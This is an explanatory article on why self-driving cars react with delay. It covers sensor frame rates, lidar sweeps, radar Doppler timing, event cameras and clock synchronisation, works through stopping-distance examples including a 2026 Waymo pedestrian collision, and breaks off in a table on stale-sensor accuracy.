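# Latency and sensor limits in self-driving cars: why their reactions are not instantaneous

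## From a hazard on the road to the brakes

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes using sensors and software instead of a human driver. Before it can slow down for a hazard, a sensor must record the scene, a computer must identify what is on the road, software must choose a manoeuvre, and the brakes must build up force. Engineers call this delay latency and usually give it in milliseconds (ms), or thousandths of a second. The car keeps moving during the delay, covering 1.4 m every tenth of a second at 50 km/h.

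A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how little time a self-driving car can have to react. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) near an elementary school while five cars stood in a queue in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The taxi braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

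### The chain, step by step

While the SUV hides the child, the sensors cannot detect her, so faster computers would not help. Once she is in view, up to three kinds of sensor can detect her. Cameras record reflected light, and only they capture colour and text, such as the colour of a traffic light or the words on a street sign. Lidar emits its own laser light, so it also works in the dark, and it builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, even through heavy rain or fog. Waymo's cars carry all three, and the company argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras alone are not enough.

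Sensors deliver their data in separate frames. Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, a study of delays in driving software, give typical rates of 20 to 30 frames a second for cameras and 10 for lidar. If a child steps out just after a frame, the child does not appear in the data until the next one, up to 33 ms later with a camera at 30 frames a second and up to 100 ms later with the lidar.

The data then go to the driving software. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the traditional, modular design, in which separate programs handle each part of the job. Perception finds the child in the data, classifies her as a pedestrian and estimates her position and speed. Prediction extends her path a few seconds into the future. Planning picks a trajectory for the car, in this case one in which it brakes hard, and control converts that into brake and steering commands.

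The main alternative is an end-to-end model, a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path. The term is used loosely. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that many systems called end-to-end still contain internal maps and object lists, and that they are grouped together because their training is aimed at the final driving behaviour. Waymo describes an intermediate design, with a few large models and a separate layer that checks every trajectory they propose. An end-to-end model removes the handovers between programs, but it still has to wait for a sensor frame to arrive and for the brakes to respond.

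The first frame that contains the child does not necessarily trigger braking either. Liu and colleagues note that driving algorithms may need many frames to detect a change in the scene. The braking command then has to travel over the car's internal network, and the brakes have to respond.

### Which delay a figure describes

Published latency figures use different start and end points, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which ones it uses. Five terms cover most of what follows.

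| Term | Clock starts when | Clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Capture delay | a sensor begins to record a scene | the sensor hands over the data |
| Sensor-to-command latency | a sensor records a scene | the software issues the driving command based on it |
| Detection delay | a hazard becomes visible | the software treats it as something to respond to |
| Actuation delay | the software issues a driving command | the brakes or steering take effect |
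| Response time | a hazard becomes visible | the vehicle starts to brake or steer |

These intervals overlap, so the first four do not add up to the fifth. Capture delay is normally part of both sensor-to-command latency and detection delay. If the software needs three frames to confirm that it has detected the child, the detection delay also includes two extra frame intervals, which do not appear in latency measurements of a single frame.

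Response time is what matters for the child, but researchers seldom report all of it. Liu and colleagues come fairly close. They add up the wait for the next frame, the running time of each software module, and the time a frame spends stalled behind earlier work, but they stop at the driving decision and leave out the brakes. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether public driving models could run on a given vehicle. They count response time from the newest camera frame to the finished plan. They treat the neural network's running time only as a lower bound, which can rule out a model as too slow but cannot show that it is fast enough.

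Yano and Azumi (2026), in *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, point out that timers add delay in Autoware, an open-source driving system. In the configuration they describe, a 100 ms timer triggers object tracking and a 30 ms timer triggers control. Data that arrive just after a timer fires have to wait for the next tick, even when every program runs quickly, so adding up the programs' running times leaves out part of the delay.

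### Latency and throughput

Throughput is the number of frames or commands a system handles per second. High throughput does not guarantee a quick reaction, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose the software works in three stages, sensing, perception and planning, and each takes 100 ms. The stages run like an assembly line, with the next frame entering sensing as soon as one moves on to perception. The software therefore produces ten results a second, but each takes 300 ms to produce and so describes the road as it was 300 ms earlier. At 50 km/h, the car travels 4.2 m in that time.

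Splitting each stage into two halves of 50 ms doubles throughput to twenty results a second, but every result is still 300 ms old. In the worst case, where the child appears just after a frame, the first result that includes her still takes 350 ms, down from 400 ms.

In *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2020) describe this difference in the low-speed driverless shuttles built by their company, PerceptIn. The shuttles' pipeline had the same three stages. The slowest stage set the throughput, while the latencies of all three added up. The team wanted ten commands a second for smooth driving, and found this easier to achieve than a short latency.

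### Whether the car stops in time

The car avoids a stationary object in its path, by braking alone, if

(total delay × speed) + speed² / (2 × deceleration) ≤ distance to the object

The first term is the distance the car travels before the brakes take hold, where the response time is the total delay. The second is the braking distance. The formula assumes that the brakes reach full force immediately and hold it, so it slightly underestimates the stopping distance.

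A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 13.8 m to stop once braking begins. If an obstacle is 20 m ahead and the total delay before braking is 0.3 s, the car travels 4.2 m before it starts to slow and stops after about 18 m, 2 m short of the obstacle. If the delay is 1.0 s, the car travels 13.9 m before it starts to slow, which leaves 6.1 m for braking, and it hits the obstacle at about 37 km/h.

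The longest delay that still avoids a collision is just under 0.45 s, and the impact speed rises steeply beyond that. A delay of 0.5 s, about 50 ms too long, results in a collision at 11 km/h. A braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, so one without quite enough room to stop is still moving fairly fast when it hits.

Both delays in the example are realistic. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that the software of a student team's driverless racing car had a latency of 277 ms in 2025, compared with typical human reaction times of 600 to 700 ms at the wheel. At the slow end, two of the large driving models that Huang and colleagues timed on a workstation graphics card needed more than a second for the neural network's computation alone.

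The distance a car travels before it starts braking is its speed multiplied by its latency, so engineers can shorten that distance by reducing latency. In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) changed only how programs on a vehicle's computer pass data to one another. Average latency from perception to decision fell from 522 to 290 ms. At 64 km/h, this shortened the emergency braking distance by 4.14 m, about the distance the car travels in the 232 ms saved.

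The same arithmetic can be applied to the Santa Monica collision, though the braking rate has to be guessed. At 7 m/s², a car still moving at 6 mph on contact needs about another half metre to stop. At 17 mph, it covers that distance in roughly 70 ms. (The figure would be 95 ms with weaker braking of 5 m/s² and about 50 ms with stronger braking of 9 m/s².) So if Waymo's speeds are right, the car would have stopped short of the point of impact if it had started braking less than a tenth of a second sooner. Neither Waymo's account nor the NTSB's gives the car's response time, so it is unclear whether the car could have braked that much sooner.

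The longest safe latency depends on the situation. Liu and colleagues estimated the limit for several scenarios by delaying the control command a little more each time until the car crashed. For a car following 10 m behind another at 35 km/h, the limit was 411 ms when the one in front suddenly slowed. At 20 km/h and the same distance, it was 622 ms. When the hazard came out from behind an obstruction 3.9 m ahead of a car doing 25 km/h, the limit was 160 ms.

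### A worked case: PerceptIn's shuttle

Companies rarely publish a full breakdown of their vehicles' delays, so the shuttle that Yu and colleagues described in 2020 is still cited, though it is now a historical example. PerceptIn's two-seat pods and eight-seat shuttles had a top speed of 20 mph and used cameras, radar and sonar, but no lidar.

At its typical speed of 5.6 m/s (20 km/h) the shuttle braked at about 4 m/s², so its braking distance was about 4 m. Its computer took 164 ms on average to turn sensor input into a control command. The command took another 1 ms to cross the vehicle's internal network, and the mechanical parts took about 19 ms to start reacting. The shuttle traveled another 1 m during these 184 ms, so on average it could avoid anything at least 5 m away.

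In the worst case, computing took 740 ms. At the same speed and with the same brakes, the car could then avoid only objects at least 8.3 m away, over 3 m farther than with the average computing time of 164 ms. That average is close to the best case of 149 ms, so it is a poor guide to the worst case. Engineers call the latency of the slowest cases, such as the slowest one in a hundred, tail latency. PerceptIn added an emergency path from radar and sonar straight to the vehicle's controls, partly to cover these cases.

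Even the 5 m figure is slightly optimistic, because Yu and colleagues start timing when a sensor registers the object, which leaves out the wait for the next frame. With cameras at 30 frames a second, that wait adds at most 33 ms, or 0.2 m.

The breakdown of the 164 ms surprised the engineers. Sensing took almost half of it, mainly because of the processing that turns a camera's raw signal into a usable image. Perception took most of the rest. Planning took only about 3 ms because the shuttle just stayed in a lane or changed lanes, and never manoeuvred within one. When the team ran the finer-grained planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system on the same computer, it took 100 ms.

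Each component's share of the delay varies between vehicles. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) attributes about 120 ms of a remotely driven test vehicle's delay to the camera and about 270 ms to the steering. The mechanical parts of PerceptIn's shuttle account for only 19 ms. The steering figure is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the other delays from a measured total, and it includes the steering controller's delay as well as the movement of the wheels. Even so, the gap is too wide to assume that PerceptIn's proportions apply to other cars.

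Halving the shuttle's sensing time would have reduced the minimum distance at which it could avoid an object by more than 20 cm, while halving its planning time would have reduced it by less than a centimetre.

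## How long cameras, lidar and radar take to capture a scene

Sensing took almost half of the PerceptIn shuttle's computing time, even though signals reach the sensors almost instantly. Light from an object 60 m away reaches a camera in 0.2 microseconds (µs), or millionths of a second. Sensing takes longer because a camera has to collect light for several milliseconds, a lidar has to point its lasers in thousands of directions, and a radar has to follow an echo long enough to work out how fast the object is moving.

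### From light to a usable picture

A hazard may appear at any point between camera frames, so the wait for the next frame averages half the frame interval. Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras*, say driver-assistance cameras run at 30 to 45 frames a second, which makes the average wait 11 to 17 ms. Newer hardware is in the same range. Sony (2025) gives a maximum of 45 frames a second for the IMX828, an 8-megapixel sensor for cars, when it reads out every pixel.

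A fast camera shortens the wait only if the software uses the extra frames. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes a production driving computer from Sony Honda Mobility. Its cameras deliver a frame every 33 ms, but the main chain from camera to planner starts a new pass only every 100 ms. If a child steps out just after one pass begins, the next may not start for up to 100 ms. The average wait is 50 ms, three times what it would be if a pass started with every frame.

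Each pixel then collects light during the exposure. Saito and colleagues take the middle of the front camera's exposure as the time of each frame, which makes sense because the blurred image of a moving object is centred on where the object was at that moment. Their main result, an average of 296 ms from camera shutter to finished plan, therefore leaves out the wait for the frame and the first half of the exposure.

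The sensor then reads out its pixels line by line. Most car cameras also expose the lines one after another, so one edge of the picture is slightly older than the opposite edge. For a sensor with a maximum of 45 full frames a second, the difference can approach 22 ms, long enough for a car crossing at 50 km/h to move 0.3 m and appear distorted. *Sony Semiconductor Solutions to Release CMOS Image Sensor for Automotive Cameras* (2023) describes a 17-megapixel sensor that reads out horizontally, where typical sensors read out vertically, which makes it easier to synchronize with a scanning lidar.

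After readout, the raw data travel to a processor that fills in colour, reduces noise and adjusts brightness. Yu and colleagues found that exposure and transfer took a fixed time on PerceptIn's shuttle, but the time for this processing varied by about 10 ms from frame to frame. By the time a frame had passed through the operating system to the driving software, the variation could be as much as 100 ms. Software can correct for a fixed delay by subtracting it, but not for one that changes unpredictably.

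Suppose a camera runs at 30 frames a second with a 10 ms exposure and a 22 ms readout. A hazard appears, on average, 17 ms before the next exposure starts, so the last line of the image leaves the sensor 17 + 10 + 22 = 49 ms after the hazard appears. At 50 km/h the car travels 0.7 m in that time, and image processing still isn't finished.

### Blur or noise in the dark

At night a camera can gather enough light by using a longer exposure, but anything that moves during the exposure blurs. A car moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) travels 0.2 m during a 10 ms exposure. The camera can instead keep the exposure short and amplify the weak signal, but this also amplifies the noise.

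The amount of blur depends on the direction of movement. An object 20 m straight ahead looks only 1% larger once the car is 0.2 m closer, so it stays fairly sharp. A vehicle crossing the road moves sideways across the image and blurs far more. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded a driving dataset with a camera that has 1,920 pixels across a 45-degree view (*Toward Deep Representation Learning for Event-Enhanced Visual Autonomous Perception*). With that camera, a car crossing 20 m ahead at 50 km/h would blur across about 32 pixels in a 20 ms exposure, but fewer than 2 in a 1 ms exposure.

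A pedestrian who appears nearly 60 pixels wide and crosses at 1.5 m/s would smear over only 3 or 4 pixels in a 20 ms exposure. A fairly long exposure is therefore probably better for slow pedestrians, but not when the car is turning. A turn of 30 degrees a second shifts everything in the picture by about 24 pixels in 20 ms.

As a compromise, Li and colleagues set the camera to adjust its exposure first, between 1 and 20 ms, and then add up to 30 decibels of gain, roughly a 32-fold amplification. They also note that an ordinary camera applies one exposure to the whole picture. In a tunnel, an exposure long enough to show the dark walls turns the daylight at the exit white, and one short enough to show the exit leaves the walls black.

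Sensors with a high dynamic range ease that problem by recording very bright and very dark areas together. They still cannot shorten the exposure freely, because many traffic lights and car lamps use LEDs that flash too quickly for people to notice. If an LED flashes 100 times a second, an exposure much shorter than 10 ms can fall entirely within the dark phase, making a red light look switched off. Sony's IMX828 has a mode that prevents this but reduces the dynamic range to 120 decibels, from 150 when dynamic range has priority.

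Software can also reduce noise by combining successive frames, which Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) lists as a function of the company's custom sensor-processing chip. Simply averaging four frames halves random noise, but at 30 frames a second they span 100 ms, so a moving object smears unless the software first aligns its positions across the frames. Waymo does not say how many frames its chip combines.

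### Why a lidar sweep has no single age

A lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to return. The round trip to an object 200 m away takes 1.3 µs, but each pulse covers a single direction. A spinning lidar therefore fires a column of lasers repeatedly as it rotates, and software combines the points from each full turn into a sweep. At ten turns a second (10 Hz), a sweep takes 100 ms.

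Ten scans a second is still a common rate, even in lidars that do not spin. The manufacturer Hesai lists 10 Hz for both its long-range ATX, which scans 120 to 140 degrees instead of a full circle, and its short-range, solid-state FTX. Some vehicles use faster lidars, such as the one in Saito and colleagues' system, which delivers data every 50 ms.

In a 10 Hz lidar sweep, the first point is almost 100 ms older than the last. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m in that time, so the lidar measures the points from different positions. To correct for this, the computer records when each point was measured and uses wheel and motion sensors to work out how the car moved during the sweep. It then shifts each point to where it would lie relative to the car at a single moment, often the end of the sweep.

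Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h and its lidar measures a parked van 20 m ahead, 60 ms before the sweep ends. The car covers about 0.8 m in that time, so the software correctly moves the van's points to 19.2 m. If the van were instead an oncoming car also doing 50 km/h, the software would still move the points to 19.2 m, because it corrects only for the self-driving car's movement. The oncoming car would also have covered about 0.8 m, so it would actually be 18.3 m away.

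The error is mostly in a vehicle's position, because a spinning beam crosses any one vehicle quickly. The beam takes about 7 ms to cross a 4.5 m car seen side-on from 10 m away, which fills about 25 degrees of the circle. If the car is moving at 50 km/h, it appears about 0.1 m too long or too short, depending on whether it moves with the beam or against it. The error is larger when a vehicle straddles the direction where the sweep begins and ends. Measurements of one part are then almost 100 ms older than those of the part next to it, and at 50 km/h the two parts are out of line by up to 1.4 m.

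To correct for other vehicles' motion, the software needs to know their speed, which it usually estimates by comparing their positions in successive sweeps. A car that has only just appeared isn't in any earlier sweep, so the software has to accept the error or wait another 100 ms for the next sweep.

### Passing on the sweep in slices

Many driving programs start detecting objects only after the sweep is complete. A hazard's detection is therefore delayed first until the beam reaches it and then until the sweep ends. At 10 Hz, each delay averages 50 ms over all directions and lasts up to 100 ms, so together they average 100 ms and can reach 200 ms.

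A lidar sends out its measurements while it turns, however, so the software can start before the sweep is complete. If the software processes the sweep in ten slices of 36 degrees, the second wait, for the slice to finish, shrinks to 5 ms on average and 10 ms at most. The total falls to 55 ms on average and 110 ms at most. The first wait, for the beam to reach the object, doesn't change, because only a faster scan would shorten it.

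A boundary between two slices can cut through a vehicle. A nearby lorry may fill several slices, and its front corner alone is much harder to recognise than the whole lorry. The software therefore has to keep previous slices in memory and join new points to old ones, which brings back some of the problem of points with different ages. Slicing also produces ten times as many batches of data, and it saves time only if the computer can finish processing each one before the next arrives.

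Engineers who prefer complete lidar sweeps can still choose where each one ends. If it ends just after the beam passes the road ahead, the points that matter most for braking are the newest. But the oldest and newest points then meet close to the car's path, where splitting a vehicle in the scan would do the most harm.

### Radar and the time it takes to measure speed

A car's radar can measure speed without comparing two pictures. It sends out a rapid series of radio pulses, each rising in frequency, and calculates an object's distance from the frequency difference between the outgoing signal and the echo. If the object is moving towards or away from the radar, the echo also shifts slightly from one pulse to the next. This is the Doppler effect, and the frequency shift equals 2 × speed / wavelength.

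To separate two objects at the same distance by their speed, the radar has to separate two nearby frequencies. That takes time, much as two almost identical musical notes sound like one until the listener has heard them long enough to notice the beat. Two frequencies become distinguishable after roughly 1 / (their difference) seconds, which leads to the limit

velocity resolution = wavelength / (2 × observation time)

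Car radar usually operates at 77 GHz, where the wavelength is 3.9 mm. At that wavelength, a radar needs to observe for about 20 ms to tell apart two objects whose speeds differ by 0.1 m/s. In 10 ms it can distinguish speeds that differ by 0.2 m/s, and in 2 ms, by about 1 m/s. A faster processor does not help, because the limit comes from the signal itself. The limit applies only to separating two objects, but a radar can measure the speed of a single, clear echo more finely.

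For braking, 2 ms of radar measurement is often enough. Radar can distinguish a car approaching at 10 m/s from a parked one almost immediately. A pedestrian crossing the road is harder to distinguish, because the Doppler effect captures only movement along the line between the radar and the object. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s, at 80 degrees to that line, moves along it at only 0.26 m/s, so radar needs about 7.5 ms to separate that person from a stationary object at the same distance and in the same direction.

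A longer observation lets a radar measure speed more precisely, but it also blurs moving objects, much as a long exposure does in a camera. An object closing at 20 m/s comes 0.4 m nearer in 20 ms. A radar that can separate objects 0.15 m apart in distance then spreads the object's echo over about three distance steps, which the software has to recombine. Car radars commonly repeat the whole measurement 10 to 20 times a second, so a new object may also go unmeasured for 50 to 100 ms until the next one starts, which is longer than the observation itself takes.

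Even so, radar can be the quickest way to measure an object's speed. A camera needs at least two frames, and a 10 Hz lidar needs two sweeps 100 ms apart. On the PerceptIn shuttle, Yu and colleagues tracked objects with radar instead of a camera-based program. Their radar could not tell what an object was, so they had to match its tracks to the objects in the camera images. The matching took 1 ms, about a hundredth of the time the camera-based program needed. The shuttle's emergency path, which used radar and sonar, had a latency as low as 30 ms, about a fifth of the normal path's best case.

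### Event cameras

The pixels in an event camera work independently rather than capturing frames together. Each pixel sends a signal, called an event, when its brightness has changed by more than a set proportion. The event contains the pixel's position, the time, and whether the brightness rose or fell. The review *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* gives a time resolution of 1 to 10 µs for event cameras, compared with 10 to 100 ms between the frames of conventional cameras. A pixel that registers no change sends nothing, which keeps the amount of data small.

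An event camera records little of an object that stays still in its view, so Gehrig and Scaramuzza combined one with an ordinary colour camera running at 20 frames a second. In their 2024 design, one neural network analyses each image. A second, lighter network reuses the first one's intermediate results and updates the detections with every event during the 50 ms until the next image. They report a perceptual latency, the time from a change in the scene to its readout from the sensor, of 0.2 ms. An ordinary camera would need to run at 5,000 frames a second to match that. Their pair of cameras produced only 4% more data than a single car camera running at 45 frames a second.

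The 0.2 ms figure excludes all computing time. The new design needed about 10,000 times less calculation than earlier methods but ran only 3.7 times faster, and Gehrig and Scaramuzza expected further gains to require specialised chips. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 100, a detector that used images alone lost 10.8 points over the 50 ms after a frame, while the combined system lost none. But the test left out objects that appeared or disappeared between frames, so it measured how well the system followed objects already in view. The only evidence of how it handles a car or pedestrian just entering the view comes from a handful of example scenes.

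Event cameras also slow down in poor light. *Characterization of Event-Based Vision Sensors for High-Speed Optical Instrumentation* (2026) measured less than 5 µs to the first event under controlled laboratory light. The review *Event Vision Sensor* (2025) gives a few milliseconds for pixels at normal settings and notes that faster settings increase noise. Sengupta's *Demystifying Event-Based Camera Latency*, a US Army Research Laboratory study, found that the settings alone could increase average latency tenfold and that the worst cases could exceed 1 to 2 ms. Manufacturers' specifications are little help in judging this variation because they tend to give one typical latency at one light level, as Chassagnol, Blattner and colleagues point out in *Pixel Latency Measurements of Event Cameras* (2025). But a delay of 2 ms is far shorter than a conventional camera's frame interval, so the sensor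 itself rarely limits how quickly a car can react.

The larger delay comes afterwards, when detection software processes the events. Most such software first collects them into batches, which can last longer than a camera frame. *Bend the Clock* (Sen, Cottereau and colleagues, 2026) used 50 ms batches for driving recordings. An event then waits 25 ms on average for its batch to close, compared with 17 ms for the next frame of an ordinary camera running at 30 frames per second. One widely used detector took another 30 ms on average to process each batch on a powerful desktop graphics card.

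Sen and colleagues trained a detector to predict where objects will be 33 ms later, when its results become available. On the driving recordings, this recovered 71% of the accuracy lost to the delay. The method uses only events the camera has already recorded, so it helps with a cyclist in plain view but not with a child still hidden behind a parked car.

When the car moves, the whole scene shifts across an event camera's sensor and triggers events everywhere. Huang, Allebosch and colleagues describe in *Low Latency Pedestrian Detection Based on Dynamic Vision Sensor and RGB Camera* how hard it is to separate these events from those of a moving pedestrian. The opposite problem arises behind a vehicle travelling at about the same speed, which hardly moves in the image and so produces few events. In Li and colleagues' tests on 4.8 hours of driving data, detectors that used only events did worse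 overall than those that used ordinary images, and detectors that combined the two did best.

Li and colleagues also estimated the time left before a collision, a task that should suit event cameras well. For vehicles less than three seconds from contact, a simple network's error with event data was less than half its error with images. When they trained both versions to focus on how fast the vehicle grows in the image, the advantage shrank to about 5%, so most of the early gap came from the training method rather than the sensor. Their final network, which uses both kinds of camera, ran in 4.55 ms on a small computer suitable for vehicles, but another program first has to find the vehicle in the image. All these tests used recordings, and Li and colleagues did not establish how fast sensing must be to benefit a car that brakes based on these estimates.

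## Putting all sensors on one clock

Cameras, lidars and radars work at different rates and deliver their data with different delays, so the newest data from each sensor rarely describe the same moment. This causes problems when software combines the data into one description of the scene, a process called sensor fusion. Suppose a cyclist crosses the road at 5 m/s and the software pairs a camera image with lidar points from 100 ms earlier. Her lidar points are then half a metre behind her position in the image. The points that line up with her in the image may come from a wall behind her, so the software could assign her the wall's distance.

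To avoid this, Yu and colleagues require that all sensors record at the same instant and that every piece of data carry an accurate timestamp of when the sensor recorded it, not when it reached the driving software. If the sensors record at slightly different times, software can partly correct for the gap, but only if the timestamps are right, because nothing else in the data shows the gap.

### How large an error matters

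PerceptIn's engineers worked out a tolerance for detecting cars. In *The Matter of Time* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021), they take a car 4.09 m long, with one box drawn around it from camera data and another from lidar data. If the car moves a distance d between the two recordings, the boxes' shared area, as a fraction of the total area they cover, is

overlap = (length − d) / (length + d)

The overlap falls to one half when d is a third of the car's length, or 1.36 m. A car moving at 10 m/s covers that distance in 136 ms, and one at 20 m/s in 68 ms. The distance is shorter for smaller road users. By the same formula, the time limit is about 110 ms for a pedestrian 0.5 m wide who crosses at 1.5 m/s, and 44 ms for a running child 0.4 m wide who crosses at 3 m/s.

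Measuring distance with two cameras requires much closer timing. A stereo pair works out distance from how far an object shifts between the left and right images. If one camera fires late, the object's own movement adds to that shift or subtracts from it:

measured distance = true distance × camera spacing / (camera spacing − sideways movement)

On PerceptIn's shuttle, Yu and colleagues found that a 30 ms offset between the stereo cameras could cause depth errors of 5 m or more. Suppose two cameras with this offset are 0.5 m apart and a car 20 m away crosses at 10 m/s. The car moves 0.3 m between the two images, so the software places it 50 m away, or 12.5 m away if it is crossing in the other direction.

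The shuttle also estimated its position by combining camera images with readings from a motion sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Liu, Yu and colleagues report that a 40 ms offset between the two caused errors of up to 10 m in position and up to 3 degrees in heading. Such errors grow because the program calculates each position by adding a small movement to the previous one. A vehicle with a heading error of 3 degrees is 10 m off to the side after about 190 m.

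### Why late timestamps fail

The simplest way to timestamp sensor data is for the driving program to record when they arrive. On the shuttle, those timestamps would be wrong by an unpredictable amount, because the time images took to reach the program varied by up to 100 ms. At 5.6 m/s, the shuttle travels more than half a metre in that time.

The motion sensor delivered 240 readings a second, and its small packets needed far less processing than images. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an image therefore reaches the program together with a motion reading taken 29 ms, or seven readings, later. A program that timestamps data on arrival would treat the two as simultaneous.

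Starting the sensors from software has the same weakness. The commands to the camera and the motion sensor pass through different drivers, so even commands issued together arrive at different times.

### Sharing the time

Many vehicles get the time from navigation satellites, which carry atomic clocks. A receiver in the vehicle produces an electrical pulse at the start of every second, and a separate message gives the time of that pulse. *AutoRally An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018) describes this arrangement in a small robot car, and the lidar used to record the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020) set its clock the same way.

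The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) can then send the time to other devices over the vehicle's data network. One clock is the leader, and the others, called followers, adjust to it. On the recording vehicle in *The GOOSE Dataset for Perception in Unstructured Environments* (2023), the leader is the navigation unit, which receives satellite time 100 times a second.

If a follower copied the time in the leader's message, its clock would be behind, because the message takes time to arrive. The two therefore exchange messages to correct for the delay. Suppose the leader sends a message at 0 µs and the follower's clock reads 130 µs when it arrives. The follower replies when its own clock reads 300 µs, and the leader receives the reply at 270 µs. The first trip seems to have taken 130 µs and the second −30 µs. Half the sum of these, 50 µs, is the true travel time, and half the difference, 80 µs,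 is how far the follower's clock is ahead. The method assumes that messages take the same time in both directions. If one direction takes 20 µs longer, the follower's clock ends up 10 µs wrong.

PerceptIn's first vehicles used the older Network Time Protocol, which runs entirely in software. According to Liu, Yu and colleagues, the protocol left timing variations of up to 20 ms between sensors, but the company needed less than 1 ms. Switching to PTP cut the variation to about 100 µs. A car at 50 km/h moves 28 cm in 20 ms but only 1.4 mm in 100 µs.

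Sensors on a single car need to share the same time, but that time does not have to be correct. The research car in *EDGAR* (2023) can set its leader clock from satellite time, but its engineers consider this essential only for communication with the outside world. A car in a long tunnel can therefore keep its sensors synchronized without a satellite signal.

### Making sensors record together

Sensors with matching clocks may still record at different moments. A hardware trigger, an electrical signal that makes a sensor record at a chosen instant, solves this for cameras. PerceptIn's trigger circuit sends 240 pulses a second to the motion sensor and every eighth pulse to the cameras, so each image has a motion reading from the same instant.

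The circuit attaches timestamps to the motion readings, which are only 20 bytes each. Images are about 6 MB, so routing them through the circuit would be inefficient. The computer timestamps each image at the camera interface, before any processing whose duration varies, and software then subtracts the exposure and transfer times. Those times must be known, so a camera that adjusts its exposure automatically would have to report the exposure time of every frame. This arrangement adds less than 1 ms to the shuttle's latency. In PerceptIn's tests, the resulting positions were indistinguishable from the true ones.

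A spinning lidar is harder to synchronise because it takes a tenth of a second to look all the way round. Engineers can phase-lock it, which means controlling its rotation so that the beam points in a set direction at a set time, such as straight ahead at every multiple of 100 ms. They can then trigger each camera as the beam crosses its view:

trigger delay = angle from the starting direction / 360° × 100 ms

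A camera that faces a quarter-turn from the start therefore fires 25 ms into the sweep. The cars in *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025), a driving dataset for researchers, trigger every camera this way. *4DLidarOpen* (2026), another such dataset, reports that its cameras and lidar agree to within 1.39 ms, compared with gaps of up to 7 ms in Waymo's public dataset. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 2 cm in 1.39 ms and 10 cm in 7 ms.

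Even a perfectly timed trigger cannot align the lidar and camera across the whole image. The beam takes 33 ms to cross a 120-degree camera view, so if the camera fires when the beam is in the middle, the lidar scans objects at the edges up to 17 ms earlier or later. *CATS-V2V* (2025) corrects for this by working out when the lidar scanned each object and pairing that object with the camera frame nearest to that time. Pairing whole frames by their nearest timestamps gave an average overlap of 0.37 between the two sensors' views of an object, on a scale from 0 to 1. A better way of pairing whole frames raised this to 0.45, and pairing each object separately raised it only slightly further, to 0.46.

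Matching cameras to a lidar can also make the cameras slower to detect a hazard. The cameras on Zoox's robotaxis run at 10 frames a second to match the lidars (Fan, Zuo and colleagues, 2025, *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*). The average wait for the next frame is 50 ms, three times as long as at 30 frames a second. The cameras in *4DLidarOpen* run at 20 frames a second, which halves the average wait to 25 ms, but the lidar beam is pointing in the opposite direction from the camera for every second image.

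Zoox fires its radars at staggered times, rather than phase-locking them, so that they do not interfere with one another. The software has to rely on the radars' timestamps.

### A trigger experiment beside a school

In July 2026, Agrawal, Bhanderi and colleagues published a cheap, open-source trigger circuit in *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System*. They tested it on a mast near an elementary school. At the start of each sweep, a lidar sent a pulse to a small Arduino controller, which passed it on to three cameras with a separate delay for each. The controller's own timing varied by only a few microseconds.

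The team tried three delays for each camera while a car, a bicycle and a pedestrian passed. For each delay, they measured what share of the lidar points on a road user fell inside that road user's outline in the image. They judged the best delays to be 30 ms for the left camera, 50 ms for the middle and 65 ms for the right. With the left camera at 30 ms, 82% of the points on the pedestrian and 93% of those on the car fell inside the outline at distances within 15 m.

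The delays follow the order in which the beam reaches the cameras, but their exact values are less certain. For a pedestrian 30 to 50 m from the left camera, the share was 56% at a delay of 30 ms and 25% at 35 ms. A person walking at 1.5 m/s moves less than 1 cm in those 5 ms, far too little to explain the drop. The team recorded each setting in separate scenes, and differences between them probably account for most of the drop. The circuit works, but the results are not enough to conclude that 30 ms is better than 25 ms. Agrawal and colleagues also built a version for a car with seven cameras, but checked only that it functioned.

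### When one sensor's data arrive late

Sensors that record at the same moment can still deliver their data at different times. Fan and colleagues examined a 30-minute log from a Zoox vehicle in busy traffic, chosen to stress the system, and found cases where camera or lidar data were a full frame behind.

Several studies have measured how this affects programs that locate objects in three dimensions. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) and *Timealign* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2024) replaced current lidar data with the previous frame. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) froze half of the frames from one sensor, so the program received repeated old data. The table gives accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The rows use different programs, datasets and scoring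 rules, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Test | Disturbance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahriar and colleagues, cars, KITTI dataset | lidar one frame late | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| Shahriar and colleagues, cars, nuScenes dataset | lidar one frame late | 88.8 | 30.5 |
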